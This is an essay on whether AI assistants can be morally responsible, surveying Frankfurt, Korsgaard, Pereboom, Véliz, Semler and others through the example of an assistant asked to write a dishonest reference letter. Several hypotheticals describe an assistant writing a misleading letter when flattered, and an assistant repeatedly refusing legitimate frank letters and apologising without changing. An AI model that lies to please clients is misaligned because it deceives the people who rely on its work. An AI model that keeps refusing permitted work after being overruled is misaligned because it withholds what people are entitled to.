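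Frankfurt said that members of another species could be persons in his sense, so his account doesn't exclude machines on principle. But an assistant would have to care whether its tendency to please or its tendency to tell the truth decides what it does. Skilful deliberation about how to please a client would not show that it cares, because a clever wanton could do the same. Writing "I want to be honest" would also be poor evidence. Better evidence would be the assistant noticing that it kept giving in to its tendency to flatter clients and asking for someone else to check its letters, much as a drinker might ask a friend to keep the bottle.

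Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that desires about desires are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should count as the agent's own point of view. Someone could be a wanton about those too. Frankfurt had already seen that the series of higher-order desires might go on forever, and his answer was that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of his desires. But he also allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, and firmness doesn't seem to give a capricious decision more authority.

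The objection matters for machines because extra levels are easy to build. An engineer could give the three-input scorer a supervisor program that lowers the weight on client benefit whenever that weight exceeds a limit. The supervisor would regulate what influences the scorer, but it would understand no better than the scorer what is worth doing.

### Korsgaard on endorsing a desire

On Korsgaard's view, people reflecting at the higher level look for a reason to act and don't just form another preference. *The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992), a pair of lectures later expanded into a book, starts from the fact that people can notice their own impulses and step back from them. The teaching notes *Reflective deliberation* quote her description of someone who feels a powerful impulse to act and asks, "Is this desire really a reason to act?" She holds that the desire gives the person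 a reason only if the person endorses it on reflection.

Korsgaard argues that we decide whether to endorse an impulse by consulting principles, which express what she calls practical identities, the descriptions under which people value themselves. A clerk who values being a trustworthy colleague can't write a misleading letter without betraying something she values about herself. Korsgaard also argues that valuing any such identity commits us to valuing humanity in everyone, which is much more controversial. G. A. Cohen replied with the example of a Mafioso whose identity as a man of strength and honour commits him to doing terrible things.

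Cohen's Mafioso is a problem for Korsgaard's attempt to derive morality from reflection, but not for the idea that self-government makes an agent open to appraisal. We can condemn him because he has considered how to live and endorsed his life as a Mafioso.

In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on the lectures, Thomas Nagel observes that as we learn about ourselves through reflection, we keep facing new decisions about what we find. Some facts leave us nothing to decide, such as the fact that we are mortal. Similarly, an AI assistant could do little about the length of text it can process, but if it learned that it tended to flatter people, it could in principle accept or resist that tendency.

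On Korsgaard's view, a machine must be able to question one of its own tendencies and act on the answer. Suppose the owner points out that the assistant has refused to write three frank letters in a row because they mentioned an injury. A self-governing assistant would ask whether its reluctance was protecting anyone, see that it wasn't, and write the fourth letter. An assistant that apologised thoughtfully and then refused again would be describing its inclination without governing it.

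Huckleberry Finn is a problem for both accounts. He helps Jim escape while believing that he shouldn't, so in Frankfurt's terms he looks rather like the unwilling addict. A strict demand for endorsement would deny him any credit, as would Podschwadek's standard. The more plausible version requires an agent to be able to reflect on its motives and act on the result, but doesn't require it to endorse every motive it acts on. Huck has that ability, although he uses it badly. On this version, self-government is a condition for being open to appraisal at all, and Arpaly's account can still explain what earns praise.

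### Recognising an action as one's own

An agent can't stand behind or regret an action unless it knows that the action is its own. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, think this requirement is the main obstacle to holding AI systems responsible. They reached this conclusion by asking whether either of the usual conditions for responsibility (control and knowledge) excludes machines in principle.

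Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller understand control as reasons-responsiveness, so a system has control only if it detects the morally relevant features of its situation and responds to them. A sceptic might object that a machine has no detector for "someone needs help". Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that we don't seem to have one either. They say we instead notice that a swimmer is shouting and waving her arms, which machines can also detect. They add that control doesn't always require deliberation.

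The knowledge condition concerns what the agent is doing, whether that is right or wrong, what may follow, and what else the agent could do. Following Levy, they require only that the agent can easily retrieve this information and that it guides the agent's conduct, even when the agent isn't thinking about it, as a distracted driver's knowledge of the traffic guides their driving. They point out that AI systems can already predict consequences and compare alternatives, in some fields better than people can.

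They oversimplify what it takes to represent an action's moral status. They say it seems to require only a function that assigns labels such as "permissible" or "wrong" to actions in various circumstances, which a system could adjust with feedback. The three-input scorer computes a simple function of this kind, and it rejects the frank letter because it has no way to determine whether the danger counts for or against it. Even a system that assigned the right labels could do so without grasping what makes anything wrong.

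Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's main point doesn't depend on this. They imagine Marta, who takes a test that changes the colour of her nose if she has COVID-19. The colour changes, but bad lighting hides it from her, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong, but not that she herself is. They conclude that she isn't responsible for going out while infected, because she lacks a *de se* representation, the kind that people normally express with "I".

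An assistant could easily be in Marta's position. Suppose the firm's log shows that "agent-7" sent a false reference last night. The assistant might read the log and condemn agent-7 without realising that it is agent-7. If it did realise, it ought to stop sending such letters and warn the employer who received one. A language model can produce the word "I" whenever grammar requires it, so we should pay more attention to whether the discovery changes what the assistant does than to whether it says "I".

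Even the right change of conduct might not settle the matter, because philosophers disagree about what *de se* representation is. Some explain it in terms of conscious experience. Sebastián has tried to explain its basic form by the role certain states play in keeping a living thing alive. On that account, the question would be whether a machine can maintain itself in the relevant way. Others deny that *de se* representation is a special kind of representation. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller acknowledge that if this last group is right, the resistance to holding machines responsible loses its best support.

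### Whether sampling is choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) thinks language models are much further from responsibility. He argues that only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible. To make a commitment, an agent must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning states that are about something for the agent itself, and be able to take its actions as its own. He thinks language models can meet neither condition.

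Keshet thinks a language model's text is like a thermometer's reading. A reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned. But a woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't has made a mistake, and her thought was about a dog whether or not anybody interpreted it.

His title refers to how a model picks its next token. The network gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities with

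$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature. Suppose our assistant is about to begin either a refusal, with a score of 2, or the dishonest letter, with a score of 0, and everything else is too unlikely to matter. At a temperature of 1 it refuses about 88% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 98%, and at 2 it is 73%.

Being able to go either way doesn't make the assistant's choice free. As Keshet says, "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". A clerk who rolled a die to decide whether to write the letter wouldn't be choosing more freely than one who thought about it.

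But this doesn't show that the model makes no choice. If an operator removed the randomness by always taking the most probable token, the network would still have to score the refusal above the letter. If a language model does anything like choosing, it does so in computing those scores, which depend partly on the considerations it has already written down. So Keshet also has to show that this computation is the wrong kind. He says it reflects learned statistical patterns and that the model doesn't recognise reasons as reasons, even when it writes out intermediate steps.

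Human choices can also be described in terms of causes, without mentioning reasons. Those causes include some randomness, since many synapses in the brain release their chemical messengers only some of the time. If such a description ruled out choosing, nobody would ever choose anything.

Keshet isn't committed to that conclusion. He allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis and says his account is compatible with determinism. But then the fact that a model maps inputs to probabilities can't show that it doesn't respond to reasons, since one process could do both. His argument has to rest on the claim that a model's states mean nothing to it.

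Keshet supports this with John Searle's argument that manipulating symbols by formal rules is not enough for understanding, and with Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols could get their meaning from nothing but other symbols. He adds that models that also process images and sound often rely on patterns in text instead of what is in front of them. These worries are serious, but they don't settle the matter. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller appeal to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of representation. On that account, a state can represent something if the system uses the state's relation to the world to perform a function that evolution or learning from feedback has stabilised.

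Current models plausibly have this kind of history, because in reinforcement learning a model samples its own answers and learns from their scores. Keshet describes training as learning to predict the next token in existing text, without sampling, which is true of pre-training but not of reinforcement learning. He could reply that a system can have representations in Shea's sense without their meaning anything to the system itself.

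He makes a more testable claim when he writes that a model may generate a statement that people ought to keep their promises and later generate a justification for breaking one, without any capacity to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent about promises too, but someone committed to keeping them will usually admit the conflict when a friend points it out. Experimenters can point out such a conflict to a model and check whether its reply acknowledges it and whether its conduct then changes.

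### What it takes to break a commitment

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a way to run such checks without first settling what a model's states mean. Because he doubts that researchers will soon be able to identify beliefs and desires from the internals of a neural network, he looks at what a system does as following a norm gets harder or easier.

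He compares three vegans. The first eats animal products when she is very hungry and nothing else is available, or to be polite. The second would eat them only if she were starving on a desert island. The third would rather die there than eat them. All three are committed to veganism, but to different degrees, which we can see from what, if anything, would make each of them give it up.

Fleig-Goldstein measures meta-reflection, the capacity to keep pursuing a goal as well as one's limitations allow when those limitations change. The limitations, which he calls constraints, include hunger, a poor memory, and misleading text in a model's input. Withstanding a change counts only if the change makes the goal harder to achieve. For example, it counts if a student does equally well on a test in 45 minutes instead of an hour, but not if the only change is that the test is on blue paper.

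If $B(x)$ is the set of constraints under which system $x$ fails, then $x$ is more strongly committed than $y$ when

$$B(x) \subsetneq B(y),$$

meaning that everything that defeats $x$ also defeats $y$, and something else defeats $y$ as well. Suppose one assistant will write the dishonest letter only if the owner invents an emergency, and another will do it for an invented emergency or for flattery. The one that resists flattery is more committed to honesty. If a third assistant gives way only in very long conversations, we can't rank it against either of them. Simply counting the constraints wouldn't help, because there is no general way to compare flattery with fatigue.

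A system may also give way because it accepts an exception to its commitment. Two castaways might both eat meat, one thinking it wrong and the other believing that veganism doesn't apply to people who are starving. Fleig-Goldstein would distinguish them by considering what each would do with more willpower. Only the castaway who thought it wrong might then refuse the meat. Similarly, if an assistant wrote the letter because it was flattered, we could remind it that an employer would rely on what it wrote. If it then withdrew the letter, the flattery had probably exposed a weakness in its commitment.

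Fleig-Goldstein thinks training can produce genuine commitments of limited strength. For example, GPT-3 would often agree that 3 + 3 = 7 if the user insisted, while the later GPT-4 held to 6. Both models are now old, and holding firm on a simple sum is a very small achievement. He also describes image generators that drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised when someone objected, and drew it again. He thinks being unable to correct a mistake is much stronger evidence against a commitment than making it.

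He argues that whether we should hold a system responsible for a failure depends on the constraint that led to it. We excuse people for failures they couldn't reasonably have learned to avoid, and we blame but may forgive them for those they could have. If a system can't improve enough to meet a norm, it isn't competent to answer for breaking that norm.

He accepts that his standard is very permissive. Under it, a smart toaster that fetched bread when it ran out and ordered more when the bread box was empty would be committed to making toast. He is happy with this result because he thinks such weak commitments differ from ours only in degree and don't make anything responsible.

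Frankfurt's addicts raise a more serious problem. The unwilling addict is resourceful and finds the drug even when dealers move and money runs short. But he would stop if he had more self-control, so Fleig-Goldstein can say he is weakly committed to giving it up. The wanton addict may be just as resourceful, and more self-control wouldn't make him stop, because he doesn't care which of his desires wins. By this measure he is strongly committed to the drug. Yet Fleig-Goldstein starts from the idea that people who are committed to something are ready to criticise themselves for falling short of it, and the wanton addict has no standard to fall short of. Likewise, an AI assistant could resist every attempt to make it dishonest without ever asking whether honesty matters.

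### Values that somebody else put there

Suppose an assistant held firmly to honesty and endorsed it on reflection. Its developer would have trained it to do both. A critic could say that the values still belong to the developer, and that any praise or blame should go to the developer.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom built a well-known argument around this kind of worry in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) and later revised it. He imagines a Professor Plum who kills a woman called Ms. White for selfish reasons. Plum wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, and he would have acted differently if his reasons had been different enough, so he meets the conditions of Frankfurt and of Fischer and Ravizza. Pereboom tells the story in four ways:

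- Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to reason, which makes his reasoning so selfish that he decides to kill White.
- Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and this leads him to the same decision.
- The community that raised Plum trained him to reason selfishly before he was old enough to resist.
- Plum had an ordinary upbringing, but the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including his decision.

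Pereboom thinks the Plum with the button clearly doesn't deserve blame, and that no step from that case to the ordinary Plum makes a relevant difference. He concludes that nobody deserves blame if determinism is true. He means blame that people deserve simply for what they did, regardless of any good that blaming them might do.

A language model's training is most like the programming and the community's training. A hidden instruction that someone slips into its input just before it decides is more like the button. But Pereboom's argument can't show that machines in particular escape blame, because its last case extends the same conclusion to ordinary people. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply similarly to the complaint that designers are the real source of what AI systems do, noting that sceptics say the same about human beings.

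Michael McKenna replies that if the ordinary Plum seems responsible, and the cases don't differ, then perhaps the manipulated Plums are responsible too. Other philosophers look for a difference between the cases. Anyone who wants to blame people but never machines has to find such a difference between a trained model and a person with an ordinary upbringing.

Fischer and Ravizza proposed that the process that leads to an action must be the agent's own, and that an agent makes it its own by taking responsibility for it. Children usually do this as their parents praise and scold them. They come to see that their choices affect the world and to accept that others may fairly respond with gratitude or resentment. They must also base this view of themselves on evidence in an appropriate way. Plum may have taken responsibility for his ordinary reasoning, but he hasn't done so for reasoning that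 a stranger controls with a button.

A developer could train an assistant to write "I take full responsibility", or to deny all responsibility, and neither statement would show that it had met these conditions. The assistant might get evidence that its choices have effects, for example from an employer's reply to one of its letters. It is harder to say what evidence could convince it that it is a fair target for resentment, since that is what we are trying to find out. The account also has the odd consequence that a person could escape blame by accepting a philosophical theory. Someone whom Pereboom had persuaded early in life that nobody deserves blame might never take responsibility.

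### Engineered agents

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), think that whether an agent is responsible depends partly on its history. Whenever critics name a capacity that robots lack, engineers can reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore grant robots all such capacities, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on their own values. They argue that a robot might still not be responsible, because it matters how it acquired these capacities. Their later paper, *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), goes further and concludes that a robot's history would deprive it of the autonomy that responsibility requires.

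The argument relies on an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who has freely become devoted to her work and puts in twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many other things more than philosophy. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly replace her values with ones like Ann's. Both women are now devoted to philosophy, but only Ann's devotion is autonomous.

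The example is convincing largely because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's own values and her ability to revise them. A new language model, like a newborn child, has no earlier values to override. Beth is more like an assistant that has worked for a year and come to care about safety on reflection, and whose developer then retrains it overnight to stop mentioning risks. The retraining might excuse what the assistant did the next morning, but it wouldn't show that the assistant had never been responsible for anything.

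Hakli and Mäkelä also compare robots with organisations, which they think are not responsible in their own right because their members control them. They admit that this argument doesn't fully apply to robots, because a robot can at some point act without continuous human control.

### How far the comparison with upbringing goes

Human upbringing is the obvious answer to the claim that trained values belong to the trainer. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves describe the son of a tyrannical soldier who absorbs his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he starts to feel uncomfortable, reflects on his life, and becomes a peace activist. They use the story to ask whether we can imagine the same of a robot, but it also shows that people can make values their own without having chosen the values they started with. The son could examine what his father had taught him, and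 he would have been responsible if he had examined it and stayed a mercenary.

The comparison also shows that more than one party can be responsible for an act. The father and the son may both be partly to blame for the killings. Frankfurt said that a person can be morally responsible for what he does of his own free will while someone else is also responsible for his having done it. So if a developer trains an assistant to please clients and it writes the electrician's letter, blaming the developer doesn't automatically clear the assistant.

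But developers have much more control than parents. They can put a model through a huge number of practice cases, measure the results, and adjust the training until they get the answers they want. Children also bring temperaments that their parents didn't choose. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute makes a similar point about dogs, which have some dispositions before people train them, whereas people engineer a machine's behaviour from the beginning. This contrast exaggerates developers' control over language models, which learn a great deal from text that many strangers wrote for other purposes. As Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller note, programmers often don't know what rules a learning system follows.

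The biggest difference is that the soldier's son later left home and had years to change his mind. A developer normally keeps a model's parameters fixed once people are using it, so an assistant that accepts a good objection in one conversation may start the next as if nobody had raised it. Some assistants keep notes between conversations, but the developer can delete these, and can also retrain a model whose conclusions it dislikes.

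A developer's power to retrain an assistant doesn't by itself remove the assistant's responsibility. The man in Frankfurt's case of the hidden device still seems blameworthy, because the device never had to intervene. Similarly, a developer that could retrain an assistant tomorrow doesn't thereby control what it does today. If the assistant can question its training while the owner waits for her letter, and can act on the answer, it governs itself on that occasion. But unlike the soldier's son, it can't yet live by new values long enough to become a different agent.

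## The view that consciousness or moral feeling is needed

An AI assistant might question its training, act on its conclusion, and still feel nothing on learning that somebody had got a severe shock. Many philosophers think such a system couldn't be a moral agent because it would lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there would be nothing it is like to be in any of its states. They rely on at least three different arguments, which are easy to confuse because the same writer often uses more than one.

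| Argument from | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | A moral agent must act, and must deliberate about what to do | Only conscious beings can act and deliberate | A system without consciousness is not a moral agent |
| Understanding | A moral agent must understand what makes it wrong to hurt people | Only beings that can suffer or feel for others can understand this | A system that feels nothing is not a moral agent |
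| Blame | An agent is accountable only if blame can reach it | Blame can reach only a being that can feel guilt or that blame can hurt | A system that feels nothing is not accountable |

The argument from action would rule out every kind of moral appraisal, since a system that never acts has no conduct to appraise. The argument from blame would rule out much less, because if it succeeds, nobody could hold an unfeeling assistant to account for writing the electrician's reference, but people might still admire it for refusing.

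Each argument rules out an actual model only if that model isn't conscious, which is unsettled. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, thinks today's language models are highly unlikely to have the kind of unified experience that leading theories associate with consciousness. He also doubts that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, though he regards this as an empirical matter. *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030* (2023) argues that some AI systems have a non-negligible chance of being conscious by 2030.

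### Action and deliberation

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma begins with conditions for moral agency that he thinks few people would dispute. A moral agent must be able to act, as a dog can but a tree can't, because a tree doesn't grow leaves on purpose. It must also choose its acts freely. A man injected with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry hasn't freely chosen what he does next. Finally, a moral agent must know right from wrong. It needs concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", a grasp of basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people, and the ability to recognize the facts that make a principle relevant and apply it to clear cases.

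Himma acknowledges that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, but he thinks it reasonable to suppose that they all require it. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) call this the standard view and trace it to the idea that moral deliberation seems to require consciousness. They think current systems lack even basic agency, but they allow that future systems could have limited moral agency without consciousness.

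The idea is appealing because when a clerk deliberates about the letter, the danger to strangers comes before her mind, and it's hard to imagine weighing anything without a mind. But "before her mind" could mean either that she has an experience or just that the information is available for her to remember, reason about and act on. Philosophers call the second "access consciousness", and Semler agrees that a moral agent must have it. The argument from action has to show that deliberation also needs the experience, and not merely that the two occur together in human beings.

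Semler argues that intentional action doesn't require consciousness. On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. None of these has to feel like anything. A woman who packs her passport for a trip to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board without any feeling of wanting. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure, but if getting what you want causes the pleasure, then the pleasure is a result of satisfying the desire, not the desire itself.

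All of her examples come from conscious people. John Searle held that an unconscious state counts as mental only if it could in principle become conscious. The traveller's belief about Switzerland meets this condition, but an unconscious robot's states could not. So the examples show that an agent needn't have an experience each time it acts, but not that it could act without ever having one. Searle's condition is controversial, though. Semler points out that the main theories of belief explain it by internal representations, patterns of behaviour or causal roles, and none of them requires experience. Anyone who wants to rest the case against machines on action alone has to reject all of these theories.

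### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether a zombie that gave to charity or betrayed its friends could be a moral agent. She thinks the idea of a zombie moral agent is incoherent, and that algorithms are like zombies because they lack sentience. She uses "sentience" to mean at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

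Véliz gives the example of a robot that sees a woman struggling with heavy shopping and carries it for her. She thinks the woman's difficulty is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. She doesn't require an agent to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour. But she thinks an agent must have felt some pleasure and pain, because when we consider doing something, we imagine how it will affect people and flinch or smile at the thought.

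This argument makes one claim about knowledge and one about caring. The first is that nobody can understand what it is to hurt someone without having been in pain. The second is that "entities that do not feel cannot value", so a machine's values could only be a list of items with numbers attached. Such a list is a fair description of the scorer with three inputs.

The claim about knowledge would cover only part of morality. Véliz imagines a woman asking a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and doubts that a zombie that moved would be responding to her reason. But in Darwall's version of the case, she can also tell the zombie to move because it's her foot. The zombie could understand that reason without knowing how a crushed toe feels. Similarly, the electrician's letter would wrong the new employer by deceiving him, even if nobody ever got a shock and he never found out.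 But if the claim about caring is true, neither honesty nor safety could matter to an unfeeling assistant.

Véliz bases the claim about caring on Hume's view that beliefs can't move us to act morally without sentiments. Semler replies that most philosophers reject psychological egoism, the theory that people act only for their own benefit. If a man can help a stranger without expecting to feel good about it, good feelings don't move him to help. A system without consciousness could likewise want people to be well off, and might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying them.

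The point about egoism doesn't answer Véliz, though. A father who gives up his holiday to nurse his son isn't doing it for pleasure, but he surely has feelings for the boy, and she could say that his caring consists in these feelings. A better reply for Semler is the view, now common among Hume's followers, that a desire is whatever works with beliefs to produce action. On this view, an assistant could want strangers to be safe without feeling anything, but if caring takes more than a desire of this kind, the assistant couldn't care about them without feeling.

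Véliz also worries that blaming algorithms would let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. This is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it doesn't show that machines can't be moral agents, since more than one party can be to blame for the same act.

### What it takes to have a moral concept

Semler has a roughly functional account of concepts, on which having a concept means being able to use it accurately and appropriately and doesn't require having felt anything. Producing the right words now and then isn't enough for her. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule, such as that electricians test their wiring, from a convention, such as that they wear the firm's jacket.

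Raffaele Rodogno argued that people can't fully grasp "wrong" without moral emotions, and compared the concept to "red". A blind woman with a device that identifies colours could draw most of the conclusions that sighted people draw about colours. But she couldn't grasp why a colour makes people calm or tired, because that depends on how it looks. Semler answers that she can learn which colours calm people, and even the neural mechanism behind the effect, and that it's implausible to say she has no concept of red.

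Pain is a harder case because the feeling seems central to it. Semler grants that an unfeeling agent would lack part of the concept, but she distinguishes the concept of pain we apply to ourselves from the one we apply to others. An agent with only the second could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is bad. She thinks this is enough for the agent to know and fulfil its obligations. Similarly, a colour-blind electrician who has never seen the difference between red and green wires can use labels and a tester to learn what he needs to wire a house safely.

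The analogy works well for facts about pain, but not so clearly for the knowledge that causing pain is bad. Véliz and Rodogno doubt that an unfeeling agent can grasp badness at all, so Semler can't simply assume that such an agent would have this knowledge.

Her use of zombies has the same weakness. She says that a zombie would use moral concepts as we do, since it is functionally identical to us. To conclude that it has those concepts, she must assume that having a concept is a matter of using it. Someone who thinks that a zombie only appears to judge things wrong will reject that assumption, and the example gives them no reason to accept it.

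Semler argues that a nonconscious agent can act for a moral reason because it can believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help for that reason. But it can't have this belief or desire without the concept of rightness. Her account of moral understanding also consists largely of abilities to apply moral concepts. If unfeeling agents can't have moral concepts, they fall short on three of the four capacities she discusses, all except the capacity for action.

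### Responding to reasons and understanding them

Semler has a strong case on responsiveness to moral reasons if we grant her account of concepts. Her requirements overlap with the four tests for weighing considerations, and none of them mentions feeling. She adds that an agent must first notice what is morally relevant. People can learn that someone is in pain by seeing it, reading about it or hearing it from a friend, and she thinks it doesn't matter how an agent gets the information.

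Véliz would add that an agent must feel the pull of a reason. But people often do the right thing without feeling much, or when their feelings pull the other way. The owner's affection for her electrician tempts her to lie for him. Semler says that if we learned no feelings had influenced a woman's careful moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she was unresponsive to moral reasons.

Someone could weigh every reason correctly by looking up the weights in a moral rulebook, without understanding the reasons. Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills to describe the missing understanding. A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also infer the conclusion from the explanation and the explanation from the conclusion, and do the same in a similar but not identical case, such as the lifeguard's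 reference. Semler thinks an agent could do all this without ever having an experience.

She supports this with cases in which people understand things they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters, and we can understand why it's wrong to torment an octopus without knowing what it's like to be one. These cases don't count against Véliz, who agrees that we can understand pains we haven't had, provided that we have felt something. The few people born unable to feel physical pain can surely understand why it's wrong to electrocute a tenant, but they aren't a counterexample either, because they have felt grief and fear.

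Semler acknowledges this gap and admits that her claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough for understanding, and how having felt pain would help an agent understand the rest of morality. The second question is hard to answer. For example, it isn't clear how having felt pain would help anyone understand what is wrong with fraud.

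Her opponents could answer the first demand by comparing an unfeeling agent to a man with no sense of humour. He has learned which jokes people laugh at, but he has to take their word that the jokes are funny, and we would say he doesn't get them. An unfeeling assistant might know that cruelty is bad in the same second-hand way. But if the man could pick out the funny ones among jokes nobody had heard before, explain what made them funny, and improve the weak ones, it would be much harder to say what he didn't understand, apart from what it's like to be amused.

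### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser developed two related objections to autonomous weapons in "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015). The first is that nobody can write down morality as a set of rules, so nobody can program a machine to make moral judgements. Véliz makes a similar point about a robot told never to make people cry. That rule might be a decent substitute for not making them suffer until the robot has to vaccinate a child. A programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but other cases would need exceptions she hadn't thought of.

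Semler replies that this problem comes from how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Her reply is even stronger for language models, because they learn from examples rather than from a complete list of rules. They may still fail in unfamiliar cases, but we have to test them to find out.

The second objection is that even a machine that always reached the right verdict couldn't reach it for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare such a machine to a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war for the chance to kill its members. He obeys the laws of war and shoots only people he is allowed to shoot. Most of us would still be uneasy about sending him, and they think we should be similarly uneasy about sending a machine.

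The soldier, like Kant's grocer, does what is permitted for a bad reason, though his reason is far worse. But a machine that couldn't act for reasons couldn't act for bad ones either, so it would be more like the soldier's rifle than the soldier. The comparison also doesn't show that machines can't act for reasons. According to Semler, a later paper by Jenkins, Purves and Brian Talbot attributes this inability to a lack of consciousness but doesn't explain why consciousness should matter. So the objection depends on the argument from action or the argument from understanding. It adds a reason to care whether they succeed, because something of moral value could be missing from all of an assistant's refusals even if it had never written a dishonest letter.

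### The life behind the words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, describes Adam, whose father is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, his father will probably live another ten years in poor health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks Adam has been shallow and foolish, although there would be nothing wrong with using an app to work out mortgage payments or taking a mechanic's advice about a noisy engine.

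His explanation draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita. Anyone could do the mortgage calculation for you, but a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam comes to think he chose wrongly, he will feel remorse for his own decision, however good the app's advice was. Sparrow adds that moral advice gets some of its force from the adviser's life. A sentence that is profound when a wise person says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. A retired inspector who once lost his job for refusing to falsify a safety record could speak to the owner about her letter with an authority that the assistant would lack even if it wrote the same words, because it has never had to give up anything to be honest.

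This is a good reason for the owner not to hand her decision to an assistant. But an agent can lack moral authority and still be open to moral appraisal. A nineteen-year-old clerk may have little wisdom to offer, and we can still think well or badly of how she handles the letter. Some moral points also don't depend on who makes them. If the assistant tells the owner that her letter could get a householder killed, she should take the warning as seriously as if the inspector had given it.

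Sparrow also argues that a machine can't make ethical decisions in the full sense unless we can make sense of guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it. He finds it hard to imagine that we ever could. He says that we see remorse in people's faces and bodies, but no amount of output from a machine could remove our doubt about whether it felt any. He concludes that without a way to tell real remorse from fake, we can't credit the machine with remorse. This conclusion seems hasty, because a machine might have feelings that we couldn't verify. But he is right that remorse matters to us when we hold people responsible, and the argument from blame depends on this.

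### Blame that nobody can feel

Himma writes that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can have conscious states like pride and shame. Véliz makes a similar claim about punishment. She says that locking a robot in a cell might make a good show, but losing its freedom can't punish something that doesn't value freedom.

She is probably right about punishment, which has to be unwelcome to whoever receives it. But we can praise an honest Roman senator without supposing that our praise will please him. Semler says that if we praise agents to make them happy, praising an unfeeling one would be pointless, but it could still be praiseworthy. The same goes for contempt. So even if the argument from blame succeeds, it doesn't rule out a low opinion of an unfeeling assistant's character.

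Accountability is more difficult because people who blame someone want a response. Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate its victim. She sees no reason not to hold it responsible. If the electrician were a zombie like this, the tenant would get an admission of fault, some money and perhaps safer wiring for the next tenant. But he couldn't feel sorry, and many people in the tenant's place would think that remorse mattered most and that an apology without it was only words.

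Whether they are right depends on what accountability is. Darwall's second-personal competence requires complying with a demand because it is legitimate, and doing so doesn't obviously involve feeling anything. Emotions are more central to Strawson's and Shoemaker's accounts, and Semler accepts that her argument won't convince people who hold theories like theirs.

She also considers the objection that her nonconscious agent isn't a true moral agent. She answers that it can act for moral reasons and be responsible for its actions, which is all her definition requires. Anyone who thinks that only conscious actions count must explain what is special about them, and would risk treating whatever people do without conscious thought as a failure of moral agency. A critic could easily avoid this risk by requiring an agent to be conscious in general without requiring each of its actions to be. A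 critic who follows Strawson could also explain why consciousness matters, because on this view being responsible means being a fit target for resentment and a fit subject of guilt. So her argument better supports the claim that we could esteem or despise an unfeeling agent than the claim that we could hold it to account.

### Psychopaths

Jenkins and Purves (2016) observe in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* that worries about machines making moral decisions often centre on the claim that robots will lack capacities such as empathy. Psychopaths lack much of it too. They show little or no remorse, guilt or sympathy for their victims, though many are intelligent and can accurately report what other people think is wrong. Suppose our electrician were a psychopath. He knew that he was supposed to test the wiring and that a tenant could die if he didn't. He skipped the test to get home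 early, and he felt nothing when he heard about the shock.

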